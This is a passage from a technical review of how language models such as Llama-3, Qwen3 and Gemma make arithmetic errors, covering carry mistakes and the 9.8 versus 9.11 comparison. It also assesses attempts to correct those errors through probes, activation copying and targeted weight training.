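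Wen and colleagues found this pattern in Qwen3-4B on 10,000 sums of three ten-digit numbers. The errors were consistent with random noise in Φ with a standard deviation of about 0.05 (R² = 0.80). With that much noise, a model would miss the carry in 147 + 255 about 34% of the time, but would wrongly carry in 142 + 250, where Φ is 0.92, about 5%. The one-column rule predicts 50% for both. Testing Llama-3 on six-digit versions of such pairs would show which account fits it better.

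Long carry chains are the worst case under either account. At the last digit of the first token, Φ is exactly 1 for 706,999,999 + 1 and 0.999999 without the added 1. Noise of 0.05 is far larger than that difference.

Two other results help show where the carry error starts. Gemma and Mistral hold little information about the last digit while they write the first, so their neurons have little of it to use. Probes read the last digit with less than 24% accuracy in every layer. In Qwen3-4B, by contrast, Wen and colleagues could read both the column sum and the carry from the last layer, though the carry reading was less reliable. A digit computed from the two readings was right 86.7% of the time. Substituting the true carry raised this to 96.0%, while substituting the true column sum raised it only to 90.5%.

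A missed carry may come from missing information in one model and imprecise information in another. Probing for the second group of digits while the model writes the first would show which is the case in Llama-3. If the second group is absent, no edit to the late neurons at that position can supply the carry.

Multiplication seems to need another explanation. *Close enough?* fitted the same noise curve to two-digit products in Qwen3.5-2B, and the curve did worse than a flat line (R² = -1.74), perhaps because each column of a long multiplication combines several partial products.

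### Long addition in larger models

Bie and colleagues at Google looked for these errors in much larger models. They gave each model 100 sums of two equally long numbers for every length from 1 to 100 digits and asked for just the answer. Accuracy fell with length in every model that did not run code, and most had a noticeable error rate at 20 digits.

They sorted the wrong answers with simple tests. A misalignment error is an answer whose first six digits match the sum the model would get by shifting one of the numbers by up to ten places. For 555555 + 123456, an answer starting with 567900 counts, because 5555550 + 123456 is 5,679,006. A close carry error is an answer whose first wrong digit is off by one next to a column that adds up to 9 or 10, counting any carry into that column. The two classes explained most errors in every model:

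| Model | Digits per token | Errors explained by the two classes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | one | 92.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | up to three | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o | up to three | 77.5% |
| GPT-5 | up to three | 62.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | one | 60.4% |
| Gemma 3 27B | one | 55.6% |

Bie and colleagues inferred the token sizes of Claude and Gemini, mainly from the token counts that the companies' software reports.

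Close carries accounted for most of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, while misalignment accounted for most of GPT-5's and Gemini 2.5 Pro's. These models date from 2024 and 2025, so their failure rates are weak evidence about systems of late 2026, though the types of error are more likely to persist than the rates.

Misalignment errors, which start before any neuron adds two digits, depend partly on how numbers are split into tokens. GPT-5 was more accurate when the numbers' length was a multiple of three, so that every token held exactly three digits. GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 most often shifted a number by three places, and the Gemini models and Gemma by one, in each case matching the size of the model's tokens. But the models with single-digit tokens made more misalignment errors overall, so uneven tokens cannot be the only cause.

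Errors at close carries seem to be independent of each other. If a model fails at each close carry with probability p, it solves a sum with n close carries with probability (1 - p)^n. About a fifth of columns are close carries, so a 75-digit sum has about 15. If p is 2%, the model would solve 74% of such sums, and halving p would raise that to 86%. This formula often came close to the observed errors, although several models did better than predicted at the last close carry. If it holds for Llama-3, an edit that makes carries more precise would help, but the model would still often get long sums wrong.

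Gemini 2.5 Pro avoided most errors when it could run code. It still failed occasionally, either because it did not run any code or because it copied the result incorrectly.

### 9.11 and 9.8

Llama-3.1-8B often picks 9.11 when asked whether 9.8 or 9.11 is bigger. Researchers have corrected this error in two places in the model, neither of which is among the arithmetic neurons described so far.

In October 2024, the research lab Transluce published its account of the model's error in comparing 9.8 with 9.11, along with Monitor, a tool that groups a model's active neurons by short descriptions of what they respond to. Among the neurons active on this question, Monitor showed groups for the September 11 attacks and for Bible verses. As a date or a Bible verse, 9.11 comes after 9.8. When the researchers switched such neurons off, the model answered correctly. On this account, feedforward neurons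 for unrelated topics cause the mistake by interfering with the comparison.

Sandoval (2025), in *Even Heads Fix Odd Errors*, a paper from New York University, places the repair in attention. The version of Llama-3.1-8B that follows instructions gave the wrong answer in a question-and-answer format and the right one in a plainer format. Sandoval ran the model on both and copied activations from the correct run into the incorrect one:

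- Copying the whole output of a layer produced gibberish.
- Copying only the feedforward output of layer 10 did not help.
- Copying the output of all 32 attention heads in layer 10 corrected the answer, while the same step in layer 9 or 11 did not.
- Any eight of the 16 even-numbered heads in layer 10 were enough, but seven were too few, and odd-numbered heads never worked.

Sandoval also tried to steer eight neurons in layers 7 to 15, chosen because they were more active in the failing format, and the error remained. This does not refute Transluce's account, because only one of the eight differed meaningfully between the two runs and Sandoval did not choose them by topic.

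The result about the heads needs replication. Sandoval reports 1,000 successes in 1,000 trials, but these repeat one question at temperature 0, where the model always picks its top-scoring token, so they amount to little more than a single observation. The paper describes testing every combination of even-numbered heads 50 times, which would take more than three million runs, but it reports a total of "more than 3,000". Nothing in the design of a transformer distinguishes even-numbered heads from odd-numbered ones, so a perfect split between them would be surprising. The paper also contradicts itself about the prompts, because an appendix gives the question-and-answer format as the one that always works.

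The repair also did not generalise. Only two of the five pairs of decimals that Sandoval tested showed the error, 9.8 with 9.11 and 10.9 with 10.11, and the repair worked only on the first. NYU Tandon's *Researchers fix Llama-3.1-8B reasoning errors with 8 even attention heads* reports a 60% gain in accuracy from the repair, but in Sandoval's paper 60% is the share of the attention pattern that the transplant has to replace.

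*Numeracy in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives a third explanation. The tokenizer splits 9.11 into 9, a point and 11, so a model that compares the last tokens finds 11 larger than 9 or 8. This cannot be the whole cause, because the model should then also put 8.12 above 8.7, and Sandoval found that it gets this pair right in both formats. The tokens may make the mistake possible, but something particular to 9.11 or to the prompt must cause it. Transluce's associations would explain why 9.11 is special. An association with dates or verse numbers could also explain the failure on 10.11, but one with the September 11 attacks could not.

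When an error can be fixed in either of two places, neither fix proves where it started. The heads in layer 10 may pass on a reading of "9.11" as a date, which the topic neurons then strengthen. Or each fix may push the final answer far enough to outweigh an error that starts elsewhere. Repeating the transplant while recording the topic neurons would help to decide between these explanations. If the neurons' activations fall when the heads change, the neurons probably depend on the heads' output.

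A repair also has to work on questions other than the one it was designed for. Switching off neurons for Bible verses might correct the comparison of 9.8 with 9.11 but make the model worse at finding a verse. A transplant from another prompt requires a format in which the model already answers correctly. Sandoval's transplant acts at layer 10, well before layers 16 to 31, where the searches found the arithmetic neurons, so strengthening those neurons would not necessarily correct this comparison.

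## Overwriting the neurons' activations

Suppose Llama-3-8B answers "226 - 68 =" with 157. To correct this during the run, a researcher has to set some neurons to the activations that go with 158. The source of those activations matters more than how often the edit works. If the researcher chooses them by already knowing that the answer is 158, the model only turns that known value into a token. The edit makes the model's arithmetic more reliable only if it works when nobody knows the answer beforehand.

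Researchers have taken the correct value from the known answer, from a second run in which the model solved the same problem, or from a probe that reads it from the model's vectors.

### Supplying the digit

Du and colleagues started from the 320 neurons whose deletion had destroyed addition in Llama-3-8B. Their linear classifier, which reads the result's digits from these neurons' activations, amounts to one table of weights for each digit place:

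```
score(d) = w(1,d) × a_1 + w(2,d) × a_2 + ... + w(320,d) × a_320
```

Here a_1 to a_320 are the activations, and the classifier picks the digit d with the highest score. A neuron matters for a digit if its weight for that digit is far from zero. Sorting the neurons by the absolute value of their weights gives a separate ranking for each digit.

In one example, the prompt is "120 + 16 =", and the goal is to make the model answer 137 instead of 136. The edit has two parts:

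1. Set the activations of the top 50 neurons for a final 6 to zero.
2. Set the activations of the top 50 neurons for a final 7 to their average over all sums that end in 7.

The average is informative only if a neuron's activations differ clearly between sums ending in 7 and other sums, as they do for neuron 10,436 in layer 28. Du and colleagues measured this difference with a signal-to-noise ratio, the gap between the neuron's average activations on the two groups of sums divided by the combined spread of the activations. The highest-ranked neurons tended to have the highest ratios.

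| Edit | Neurons per digit | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Ones digit, addition, Llama-3-8B | 50 | 81.4% |
| Tens digit, addition, Llama-3-8B | 50 | 68.1% |
| Hundreds digit, addition, Llama-3-8B | 100 | 39.0% |
| Ones digit, subtraction, Llama-3-8B | 150 | 61.4% |
| Ones digit, addition, Llama-3.2-3B | 50 | 49.4% |

An edit succeeds if the answer has the target digit, so any answer ending in 7 would count in the example. The table does not show how often the other digits stayed the same. In the ones place, success depended strongly on which digit replaced which. Turning a final 0 into a 2 worked 95.2% of the time, but turning it into a 4 worked only 29.9% of the time. Du and colleagues suspect that this reflects the helix that Kantamneni and Tegmark described, and the success rates fit a circle well. On a period-10 circle, where 9 and 0 are neighbours, an average of 96% of edits between neighbouring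 digits succeeded, compared with an average of 62% between digits on opposite sides.

Edits also succeeded more often when they changed the tens digit by an even number (77% on average) than by an odd number (61%), a pattern the paper does not discuss. A period-20 circle would explain this, because adding 20 or 40 to a result leaves its angle on that circle unchanged, while adding 10 or 30 turns it by 180°. Feucht and colleagues found neurons with period 20 in Llama-3.1-8B, and these figures suggest that Llama-3-8B has something similar.

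Edits to the hundreds digit almost never worked on sums below 200, with average success rates of 2.3% for sums below 100 and 1.1% for sums from 100 to 199. These sums make up only about 4% of the possible problems, so the classifier had few examples to learn from.

Baeumel and colleagues found a different order when they copied digit groups from another prompt, with the hundreds digit the easiest to change and the tens digit the hardest. Their test was stricter because it counted a success only when the target digit changed and the other two did not. But they also replaced a much larger share of each layer and used only sums without carries. Both methods were weaker in the 70-billion-weight model, where Du and colleagues changed the ones digit in 42.3% of additions, and Baeumel and colleagues changed the ones, tens and hundreds digits in 24%, 15% and 33.5%.

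### Was the right digit supplied?

These success rates mostly reflect changing right answers to wrong ones, since the model solves 92% of the sums without editing. In a separate test, Du and colleagues used the same method to correct the model's mistakes. Editing the top 50 neurons corrected 213 of its 388 errors in the ones place, or 55%.

The method requires knowing which digit to remove and which to put in its place. The wrong digit is visible in the model's answer. The replacement has to be the last digit of the right answer, and Du and colleagues describe no way to find it without already knowing that answer. They don't say that they supplied the digit, but the procedure they describe has no other source for it. Anyone who knows that the last digit should be 8 could instead write an 8 over the wrong digit in the model's answer, which would work every time.

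The experiment is therefore strong evidence about what the neurons do, but weak evidence that editing them can repair the model's arithmetic. Changing a few dozen neurons can push the answer toward a digit that the experimenter chooses, which deleting neurons could not show. However, the model does not calculate that digit. A calculator could supply it, and the edits would then put an exact result into the model, but they are not yet reliable enough for this. If the edits to the three digits succeeded independently at the rates in the table, all three would succeed together only about 22% of the time.

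Du and colleagues also shifted neurons tied to the operands' last digits so that the operands matched the new result. This raised the success rate somewhat on five difficult pairs of digits, for example from 21.9% to 35.3% when turning a final 9 into a 4.

### The same push on right and wrong answers

If a model's errors on one type of problem all went in the same direction, a researcher who doesn't know the answers could push the activations by the same amount on every problem of that type. Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar (2026), in *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, tested this idea on sign errors. They gave five open models, including Llama-3.3-70B, determinants of 4×4 matrices and integrals that require integration by parts, and let them write out their steps. The models sometimes wrote one wrong plus or minus sign and then did the rest of the arithmetic correctly.

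Agarwal and colleagues replayed each solution up to the sign and subtracted from the residual stream a single direction associated with the choice of sign. In Llama-3.3-70B, this turned 13 of 14 wrong minus signs in the integrals into plus signs. It left all 72 correct plus signs unchanged, but it also made correct minus signs wrong. The direction therefore affects which sign the model writes but contains no information about whether that sign is right, so subtracting it at every minus sign would fix some solutions and break others.

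The comparison between models is also relevant to the lists of arithmetic neurons, because it shows that knowing where a model writes an answer is not enough to predict how hard the answer will be to change. In all five models, most of the push toward the written sign came in the last quarter of the layers. Yet the share of errors that the push corrected ranged from 4% to 93% across the ten combinations of model and task. In Phi-4, the location was among the clearest, but the push changed almost nothing. About 15 of its layers write the sign redundantly, and the chosen sign leads by a median of 17.8 logits.

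Layer 79 of Llama-3.3-70B, one of the model's last two layers, strengthens the model's preference for whichever sign it already favors. Amplifying such a layer would make the model more certain of wrong signs as well as right ones. Late number neurons could similarly reinforce a wrong answer in short sums if the sum that reaches them is already wrong.

### Copying from a run that succeeded

When the model solved a problem in one format (symbols, Python code or a word problem) but failed on it in another, Naganna and colleagues copied activations from the successful run into the failed one.

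They first looked for neurons that matter in all three formats. For each operator, they ranked the neurons in layers 16 to 31 separately for each format, took the top k in every layer, and kept only those that appeared in all three lists. For addition, this left 784 shared neurons, about 49 per layer. Keeping the shared neurons and replacing the activations of the other feedforward neurons in these layers with their averages preserved most of the model's performance on addition and subtraction. Faithfulness was close to its maximum at 100 to 500 neurons per layer for these two operators, while multiplication and division needed more neurons to reach that level.

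The transfer itself takes three steps:

1. Find a problem that the model solves in code but not in symbols.
2. Run the code version and store the activations of the shared neurons at the last position.
3. Run the symbolic version and replace the same neurons' activations with the stored ones, leaving everything else alone.

Copying the activations of about 50 neurons per layer corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions. It also corrected 80% to 85% of the failed multiplications, whether the donor was code or a word problem. For division, word problems corrected about 90% of the failures, but code was less consistent and did worse as more neurons were copied. Naganna and colleagues suggest that the larger sets include neurons with activations specific to code, which interfere with the answer. Copying the activations of the same number of random neurons corrected almost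 nothing.

They conclude that the model fails in one format because its shared neurons are in the wrong state, not because each format has its own circuit. The first half of this is well supported. With the right activations in place, the later layers produce the right token, so those layers must be working. But the result does not show why the activations were wrong. If attention brought an imprecise representation of an operand to the equals sign in the symbolic run, copying activations from the code run would bypass that fault without fixing it.

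### What copying adds to the code answer

The donor run already ends in the right answer. Anyone who has run the problem in code can read the answer from that run, without copying anything. Naganna and colleagues counted how often three models solved the 2,520 multiplications in each format:

| Model | Symbols | Python code | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 75.4% | 96.9% | 65.3% |
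| Llama-3.2-3B | 65.0% | 90.3% | 49.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 21.0% | 73.3% | 48.2% |

Llama-3-8B failed 621 of the symbolic multiplications. If the code run had solved all 621 and copying had corrected 85% of them, symbolic accuracy would have risen to 96.3%, slightly below the 96.9% from simply using the code answer. The real figure would be lower, because some of the 78 problems that fail in code probably fail in symbols too, leaving no correct run to copy from.

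Copying also requires knowing which run is right. Naganna and colleagues chose their pairs by checking both answers against the true result. Without that check, a user would have to trust one format every time, and copying from every code run would carry over its mistakes to symbolic problems the model had solved correctly. Writing the problem as code is the simplest way to use their results to get more multiplications right.

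The experiment would be more useful in practice if the copied activations contained a general correction for any problem in the same format, because a researcher could then store one set of activations and apply it to every symbolic multiplication without a second run. Copying activations from a different problem tests for this. Suppose the model fails on "12 × 13 =" in symbols and receives activations from a code run of 11 × 14. If it then answers 156, the activations supplied a general correction and the model still did its own multiplication, but if it answers 154, they carried the answer from the code run.

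Naganna and colleagues included such a mismatched condition in their design, but their written results give figures only for matched donors and random neurons. The comparison with random neurons can't show whether the selected neurons carry information specific to each problem. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, shows that this control can be misleading on its own. In Qwen3-0.6B, zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the right answer's lead on questions about capital cities by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons had no effect. But replacing the 12 selected neurons' activations with those from other capital questions barely changed the lead. The activations were almost the same for every question, so the neurons affected the answer but carried no information specific to the question.

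In another experiment in the same paper, Yavuz used two-step questions, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France and from France to Paris. For each question, he ran the model on the first step alone and copied 12 neurons' activations into its run on the full question. Llama-3.2-1B then began its answer with the intermediate result, here France, in 9 of 11 cases. Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never changed the answer. Copying activations from an unrelated question also sharply reduced the right answer's lead, so some of the effect came from disrupting the model's computation.

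Disruption can break a right answer, but it is very unlikely to produce the one correct number among a thousand, so it cannot explain the repairs that Naganna and colleagues achieved. The new activations either correct the calculation in a general way or copy in an answer, and the other evidence on Llama favours copying. Overwriting a digit group with its activations from another prompt changes the matching digit of the result, and Feucht and colleagues could move a whole sum from one prompt to another. Most likely, the shared neurons in the failed run output a product that the code run computed.

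### Detecting an error from inside the model

If neither the answer nor a successful run is available, the failed run may still contain the right value. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, tested this on the instruction-following version of Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model that writes one digit at a time. They chose 800 three-digit additions, half of which the model got wrong, and trained probes on its residual stream at the equals sign to predict the first digit of the right answer.

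In the last layers, the best probes were right more than 90% of the time. Even if they were right on every sum the model solved, they must have found the right digit in at least about 80% of the sums it got wrong. A probe that treats the digit as an angle on a circle did as well as a small neural network, while one that treats it as a position on a line did poorly.

A probe could also get the right digit by doing the addition itself. To test this, Sun and colleagues trained probes at layer 5, which read the operands' digits with 88% to 100% accuracy. If the probes were adding, they should have been able to predict the sum from that layer too, but they could do so only from much later layers. Sun and colleagues cautiously conclude that the probes refine partial, noisy information about the result, which the model itself fails to turn into the right token. This is reasonable, though a late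 probe could still do the last part of the calculation.

They then combined what they had learned into a detector that predicts whether the model's answer is wrong, and used it on word problems that need only addition. When the detector flagged a step, they added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model redo the step. The detector flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 right ones. The two best messages corrected 11.8% of the wrong steps (about 21) and left all 22 right ones unchanged. More forceful wording corrected fewer errors and made one right answer wrong.

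The probes could often identify the correct digit, but the re-prompt contains only a notice that something is wrong. The model then has to repeat the failed calculation with the same weights and almost the same input.

### Correcting long sums with two probes

Wen and colleagues put the probes' readings directly into the answer. They test this mainly on adding three ten-digit numbers in Qwen3-4B, which writes one digit per token. They think the model estimates the carry into a column as a continuous quantity, Φ, and makes mistakes when noise pushes Φ across a whole number.

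They support this with a map of the model's final-layer vectors, one vector for each digit that the model is about to write. The vectors form ten clusters, one for each output digit, and each cluster divides into strands according to the carry from the columns to the right. Columns with the same digit sum lie along a path through neighbouring clusters. For example, if a column's digits add up to 11, the path runs as follows:

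| Carry into the column | Digit to write |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 |

Most errors fall between two clusters. In these cases the model has the right column sum but a carry that is one too high or too low. Of 705 errors at the fifth digit, 657 (93%) were off by one.

A two-dimensional map of vectors with 2,560 entries can show patterns that do not exist in the full space, so Wen and colleagues also measured distances there and found the same order along the paths. They then pushed vectors along one path and recorded when the output changed from 4 to 5 or back. A wrong 5 close to the boundary became a 4 after a push of -0.1, and a wrong 4 became a 5 after a push of 0.3. Correct answers deep inside their clusters needed pushes of about 0.5 in either direction. These results match the theory's predictions, but they come from four example vectors.

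Their correction uses two small neural networks as probes, both of which read the final-layer vector. One predicts r, the last digit of the column sum, and the other predicts Φ. A fixed rule then checks the digit that the model is about to write:

```
plausible carries = whole-number parts of all values from Φ - δ to Φ + δ

if the model's digit = (r + c) mod 10 for some plausible carry c:
    keep the model's digit
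otherwise:
    write (r + whole-number part of Φ) mod 10
```

The tolerance δ allows for noise in the second probe. Suppose a column's digits add up to 18, so r is 8, and δ is 0.1. If the probe reads Φ as 1.40, the only plausible carry is 1 and the digit should be 9. If the model is about to write 8, the rule replaces it with 9. But if the probe reads Φ as 1.04, the interval runs from 0.94 to 1.14, so carries of 0 and 1 are both plausible, and the rule leaves either 8 or 9 unchanged.

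The method does not need to be given the answer to a new problem. Wen and colleagues needed correct column sums and carries only to train the probes, and they generated these with a script for 8,000 sums. The model's vector contains the column sum and an estimate of the carry, and the rule adds the two without error to get the right value. As with Gemma, the evidence suggests that the probes were reading the model's vector rather than doing the calculation themselves. Probes on the earlier layers predicted the digits little better than chance, and accuracy jumped at layer 24 of 36.

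### How much the correction gains

Wen and colleagues compared their rule with three alternatives. In their version of re-prompting, a probe flags a digit and the model rewrites it after a corrective message. Steering adds the direction for the digit that a probe predicts to the final-layer vector. Replacement writes the digit that a probe predicts. Each cell gives the share of correct digits, then the share of sums with every digit correct.

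| Method | Qwen3-4B, ten digits | Gemma-3-4B, ten digits | Qwen3-8B, twelve digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 86.3% / 28.1% | 72.9% / 31.7% | 93.3% / 56.3% |
| Re-prompting | 79.9% / 26.1% | 71.4% / 32.1% | 88.1% / 53.6% |
| Steering | 88.3% / 28.2% | 82.1% / 30.1% | 94.7% / 57.7% |
| Replacement | 89.1% / 30.0% | 85.0% / 37.8% | 95.5% / 64.4% |
| Two probes and rule, δ = 0.1 | 89.6% / 32.4% | 84.9% / 35.8% | 94.6% / 57.1% |

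The rule beat re-prompting in all three models, by about four to six percentage points on whole sums. It also improved on all three uncorrected models, though by only 0.8 points in Qwen3-8B. The two smaller models still got most sums wrong.

Re-prompting did worse here than in the experiment by Sun and colleagues, correcting only 0.08% of the wrong digits in Qwen3-4B. Wen and colleagues suspect that the vectors from the first attempt stay in the model's memory and pull the second attempt toward the same answer. The tasks also differ. Sun and colleagues had the model redo a whole short sum, while here it had to redo one digit in the middle of a long number.

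Replacement did better than the rule on whole sums in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-8B, so most of the gain is possible without the theory about carries. Wen and colleagues present the rule more as a test of their theory than as the best way to correct sums. It is only partly convincing as a test, because a rule that worked by restoring noisy carries should do best on errors that are off by one. At the fifth digit, it fixed 96 of the 657 such errors (15%) and 12 of the 48 others (25%), though the second group is small.

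The result also depends on the tolerance, δ. With δ at 0, the rule corrected 44% of Qwen3-4B's wrong digits but changed about 6% of the right ones. One wrong digit makes the whole sum wrong, so the share of correct sums fell to 23.2%, below the uncorrected model's. The share peaked at 33.0% with δ at 0.12. Anyone who applies the method to another model would have to find the right tolerance first.

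Sums of more numbers would probably be harder to correct. In Qwen3-4B, the estimated noise in Φ grew from 0.05 for three numbers to 0.12 for four and 0.25 for five. The probe reads Φ from the same noisy vector as the rest of the model, so it can recover a carry only when that vector contains information that the model doesn't use in its output.

### What this would take in Llama-3

Wen and colleagues did not test Llama-3, and their method depends on each token holding one digit. They expect carry signals to be harder to separate in models that write several digits per token. For a short sum, Llama-3-8B writes the whole answer as one token, so there is no carry from a later token to repair. A probe would have to recover the correct answer, 158, from a run in which the model answers 157.

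The existing probes on Llama-3-8B do not show whether a probe can find the right answer when the model gets it wrong. Naganna and colleagues trained theirs only on problems that the model had solved, so replacing its answers there with the probe's could not improve them. The useful test would be on the 621 multiplications that the model gets wrong when they are written in symbols. These are few examples for training a probe with about a thousand possible answers, so a more practical start would be a separate probe for each digit, as Sun and colleagues used for the first digit in Gemma. If such probes found the right digits in the failed runs, a researcher could use them to choose the target digits for edits like those of Du and colleagues without knowing the answer.

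## Changing the weights of the located components

A researcher who overwrites activations has to do it again for every prompt, with the right values each time, whereas a change to the weights is permanent. If arithmetic can be improved at the heads and neurons identified as important, changing their weights should raise accuracy more, or damage other abilities less, than changing weights picked some other way.

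### Scaling, training and pruning

Researchers have tried three operations. They multiply the selected weights by a constant, train them while freezing the rest, or delete everything outside the selection:

```
scaling:   w_new = s × w              (selected weights only)
training:  w_new = w - η × m × dL/dw  (repeated many times)
pruning:   w_new = m × w
```

The mask m is 1 for a selected weight and 0 for any other. L is the loss, which measures the model's error on the training examples, and η sets the size of each step.

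Scaling a neuron's down vector by s has the same effect as multiplying its activation by s on every prompt. Scaling its gate and up vectors as well has a larger effect. For example, a neuron with a gate product of 3 and an up product of -2 has an activation of about -5.7. With s = 1.1, the products become 3.3 and -2.2, and the activation becomes about -7.0. Because the down vector is also 10% longer, the neuron's output grows by about 35%.

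Scaling can correct only some errors. Let G be the lead that a set of late neurons gives the right answer's logit over its closest rival, and R the lead that the rest of the model gives it. If the effects on later layers are small, then

```
lead after scaling = s × G + R
```

With G = 2.0 and R = -2.1, the model gets the answer wrong by a margin of 0.1, and s = 1.1 makes it right by the same margin. But if G is negative, a larger s makes the error worse. Scaling therefore suits the errors that Nikankin and colleagues describe, in which the neurons favour the right answer too weakly.

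### Training and pruning on short problems

The clearest results on one-step problems come from Yu and Ananiadou (2024), in *Interpreting Arithmetic Mechanism in Large Language Models through Comparative Neuron Analysis*. They zeroed each of the 1,024 attention heads in the original Llama-7B, which writes one digit at a time, in separate tests. Only three heads lowered accuracy on two-digit problems by ten points or more when zeroed. Zeroing head 22 in layer 17 reduced accuracy on addition from 96.8% to 42.9%.

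Yu and Ananiadou then trained the model with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. They applied it to one attention layer at a time, covering all 32 layers, with 18,000 two-digit problems. The original model solved 63% of the test problems. With LoRA in any layer from 1 to 9, it solved about 90%, and the gain shrank from layer 10 onwards. Some of the improvement may have little to do with calculation, because the data included problems with negative answers, such as 3 - 5, which the original model handles badly. They did not test the model's other abilities.

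Training mostly raised the activations of neurons that already favoured the answer. For "3+5=", they followed three neurons whose down vectors favour tokens such as "8" and "eight":

| Neuron | Original model | LoRA in layer 9 | LoRA in layer 19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,769 in layer 19 | 3.8 | 9.2 | 5.1 |
| 7,164 in layer 25 | 8.4 | 16.1 | 13.9 |
| 3,696 in layer 28 | 6.2 | 3.6 | 5.7 |

Across all cases, LoRA in layers 1 to 9 raised the activations of the most important neurons by an average of 42% to 59%, depending on the number of neurons counted, and LoRA in layers 17 to 30 raised them by 2% to 28%.

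LoRA changed no feedforward weights. The neurons responded more strongly because attention delivered a different vector to them, so the result does not show that scaling the neurons directly would help. The larger activations could have caused the higher accuracy, or they could just reflect a clearer signal reaching the neurons. Multiplying the same activations by 1.5 in the original model would help distinguish these explanations, but Yu and Ananiadou did not try it. The drop in neuron 3,696 also suggests that training did more than amplify every neuron.

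Their pruning experiment gives stronger evidence that the neurons matter. They deleted all but about 5% of the neurons in layers 17 to 31, keeping roughly 8,300, and trained LoRA in layer 9. The pruned model solved 82.3% of the problems, compared with 17.1% when they kept the same number of random neurons and trained in the same way. The unpruned model with the same training solved 89.3%, so the deleted neurons still contributed. Pruning layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B down to the 28 addition neurons that Feucht and colleagues found also lowered accuracy. In these tests, pruning made the models smaller and showed which neurons they can do without, but didn't make their arithmetic more reliable.

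### Word problems and the heads that read the numbers

The other studies test models on word problems, which a model can get wrong without making an arithmetic mistake. In *Interpreting and Improving Large Language Models in Arithmetic Calculation*, Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2024) used a form of activation patching to locate attention heads in LLaMA2-7B, comparing prompts such as "42 plus 34" with "42 nothing 34". They then trained only the 32 most important heads on four sets of word problems, and compared this with training the whole model on the same data. MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and CSQA, another question-answering test, measure the effect on other abilities. All scores are percentages.

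| What they trained | Weights trained | GSM8K | AddSub | SingleEq | SVAMP | MMLU | CSQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 14.6 | 30.5 | 65.4 | 34.7 | 46.0 | 59.8 |
| The whole model | about 7 billion | 24.6 | 53.7 | 68.2 | 50.3 | 40.5 | 54.0 |
| 32 located heads | 67 million | 27.4 | 50.6 | 69.7 | 55.8 | 46.4 | 59.6 |

Training about 1% of the weights did as well as training all of them and avoided the loss of general ability. The same was true of the 13-billion-weight version.

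It is less clear that the choice of heads was responsible. Zhang and colleagues deleted random heads as a test but did not train 32 random heads for comparison. Training any small set of weights might preserve general ability, because most of the model stays unchanged. The researchers also multiplied the gradients of the selected heads by the number of heads in the layer divided by the number they trained there, a factor of up to 32, so the two kinds of training differed in more than the number of weights trained.

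The 32 attention heads mostly read the operands and the operator, and the feedforward layers after them do the calculation. Yet when Zhang and colleagues trained every feedforward layer along with these heads, 4.4 billion weights in all, the score on GSM8K rose only from 27.4% to 29.2%, while MMLU fell from 46.4% to 43.9%. Training a small set of neurons instead of whole layers might work better.

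Six of the ten most important heads for sums were also among the top ten for GSM8K word problems. Deleting the other four heads in the GSM8K top ten lowered GSM8K accuracy by 26% but barely affected plain sums. These four attend mainly to text, so gains on word problems can come from better reading as well as better arithmetic.

### Multiplying weights by 1.01

Christ, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Math Neurosurgery*, tested scaling on five models, including the instruction-following version of Llama-3.1-8B. Their units are single weights rather than neurons. For each weight, they add up the following score over a set of example texts:

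```
score = |weight| × size of the input that the weight multiplies
```

A weight's score is its size multiplied by the size of its input, so a weight of 0.02 with an input of size 50 scores 1.0, more than a weight of 0.5 with an input of size 1. The method estimates which weights are specific to mathematics by taking those that score highest on mathematics problems and removing any that also score highly on reading comprehension or general knowledge.

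Deleting these weights destroyed performance on GSM8K but reduced other abilities about as much as deleting random weights did. Scaling them up raised GSM8K accuracy by 3 to 6 percentage points, with no meaningful loss on the reading and knowledge tests. The best scaling factor was 1.1 for the smaller models and 1.01 for Llama-3.1-8B, where it was applied to fewer than 0.5% of the weights.

These gains are fragile. Christ and colleagues used 200 test problems, so a gain of 3 to 6 points is only 6 to 12 more correct answers. They tried several scaling factors and several sizes for the set of weights, and reported the best result. They appear to have chosen both the factor and the size using the test problems, which tends to inflate a result. Scaling random weights also helped some models, though not consistently. Unless the changes build up over many layers, multiplying weights by 1.01 can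 change the model's choice only when two tokens are nearly tied. One changed word can alter the rest of a long written solution, so even a tiny change to the weights might matter there, but that is little evidence that it would help with a sum the model answers in one token.

The locations of the weights also don't match those expected of an arithmetic circuit. Christ and colleagues found them spread roughly evenly through the layers of Llama-3.2-1B, whereas the searches for arithmetic neurons in Llama-3-8B concentrate on the second half of the network. Word problems also require the model to read a question and plan the steps, and when Christ and colleagues deleted the weights, the model's written reasoning broke down in their example.

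### Targeted training against unrestricted training

In *Constructive Circuit Amplification*, Prakash, Ren and colleagues (2025) collected pairs of written solutions to the same word problem, one right and one wrong, and looked for the word where the error began. In one case, Gemma-2-9B correctly worked out that 67 - 38 = 29, but made its error in the next sentence by writing "no" where it should have written "the". Judging by their own inspection, most of the errors were like this one, in the reasoning rather than the arithmetic.

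To choose the components, they trained a mask over attention heads and feedforward neurons. A mask value of 1 doubles the component's output during the run. The training favours masks that raise the right word's logit above the wrong one's, with a penalty to keep the number of selected components small. They then removed the doubling and trained only the selected components' weights, for up to 50 steps. In a second version, they skipped the mask and trained all the weights.

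| Model | Before | Selected components (share of all) | All components | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 80.7% | 88.1% (0.17%) | 87.5% | 85.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 41.1% | 52.5% (1.59%) | 53.2% | 57.9% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 74.2% | 78.6% (0.44%) | 78.4% | 79.7% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 73.9% | 79.4% (0.25%) | 80.6% | 74.6% |

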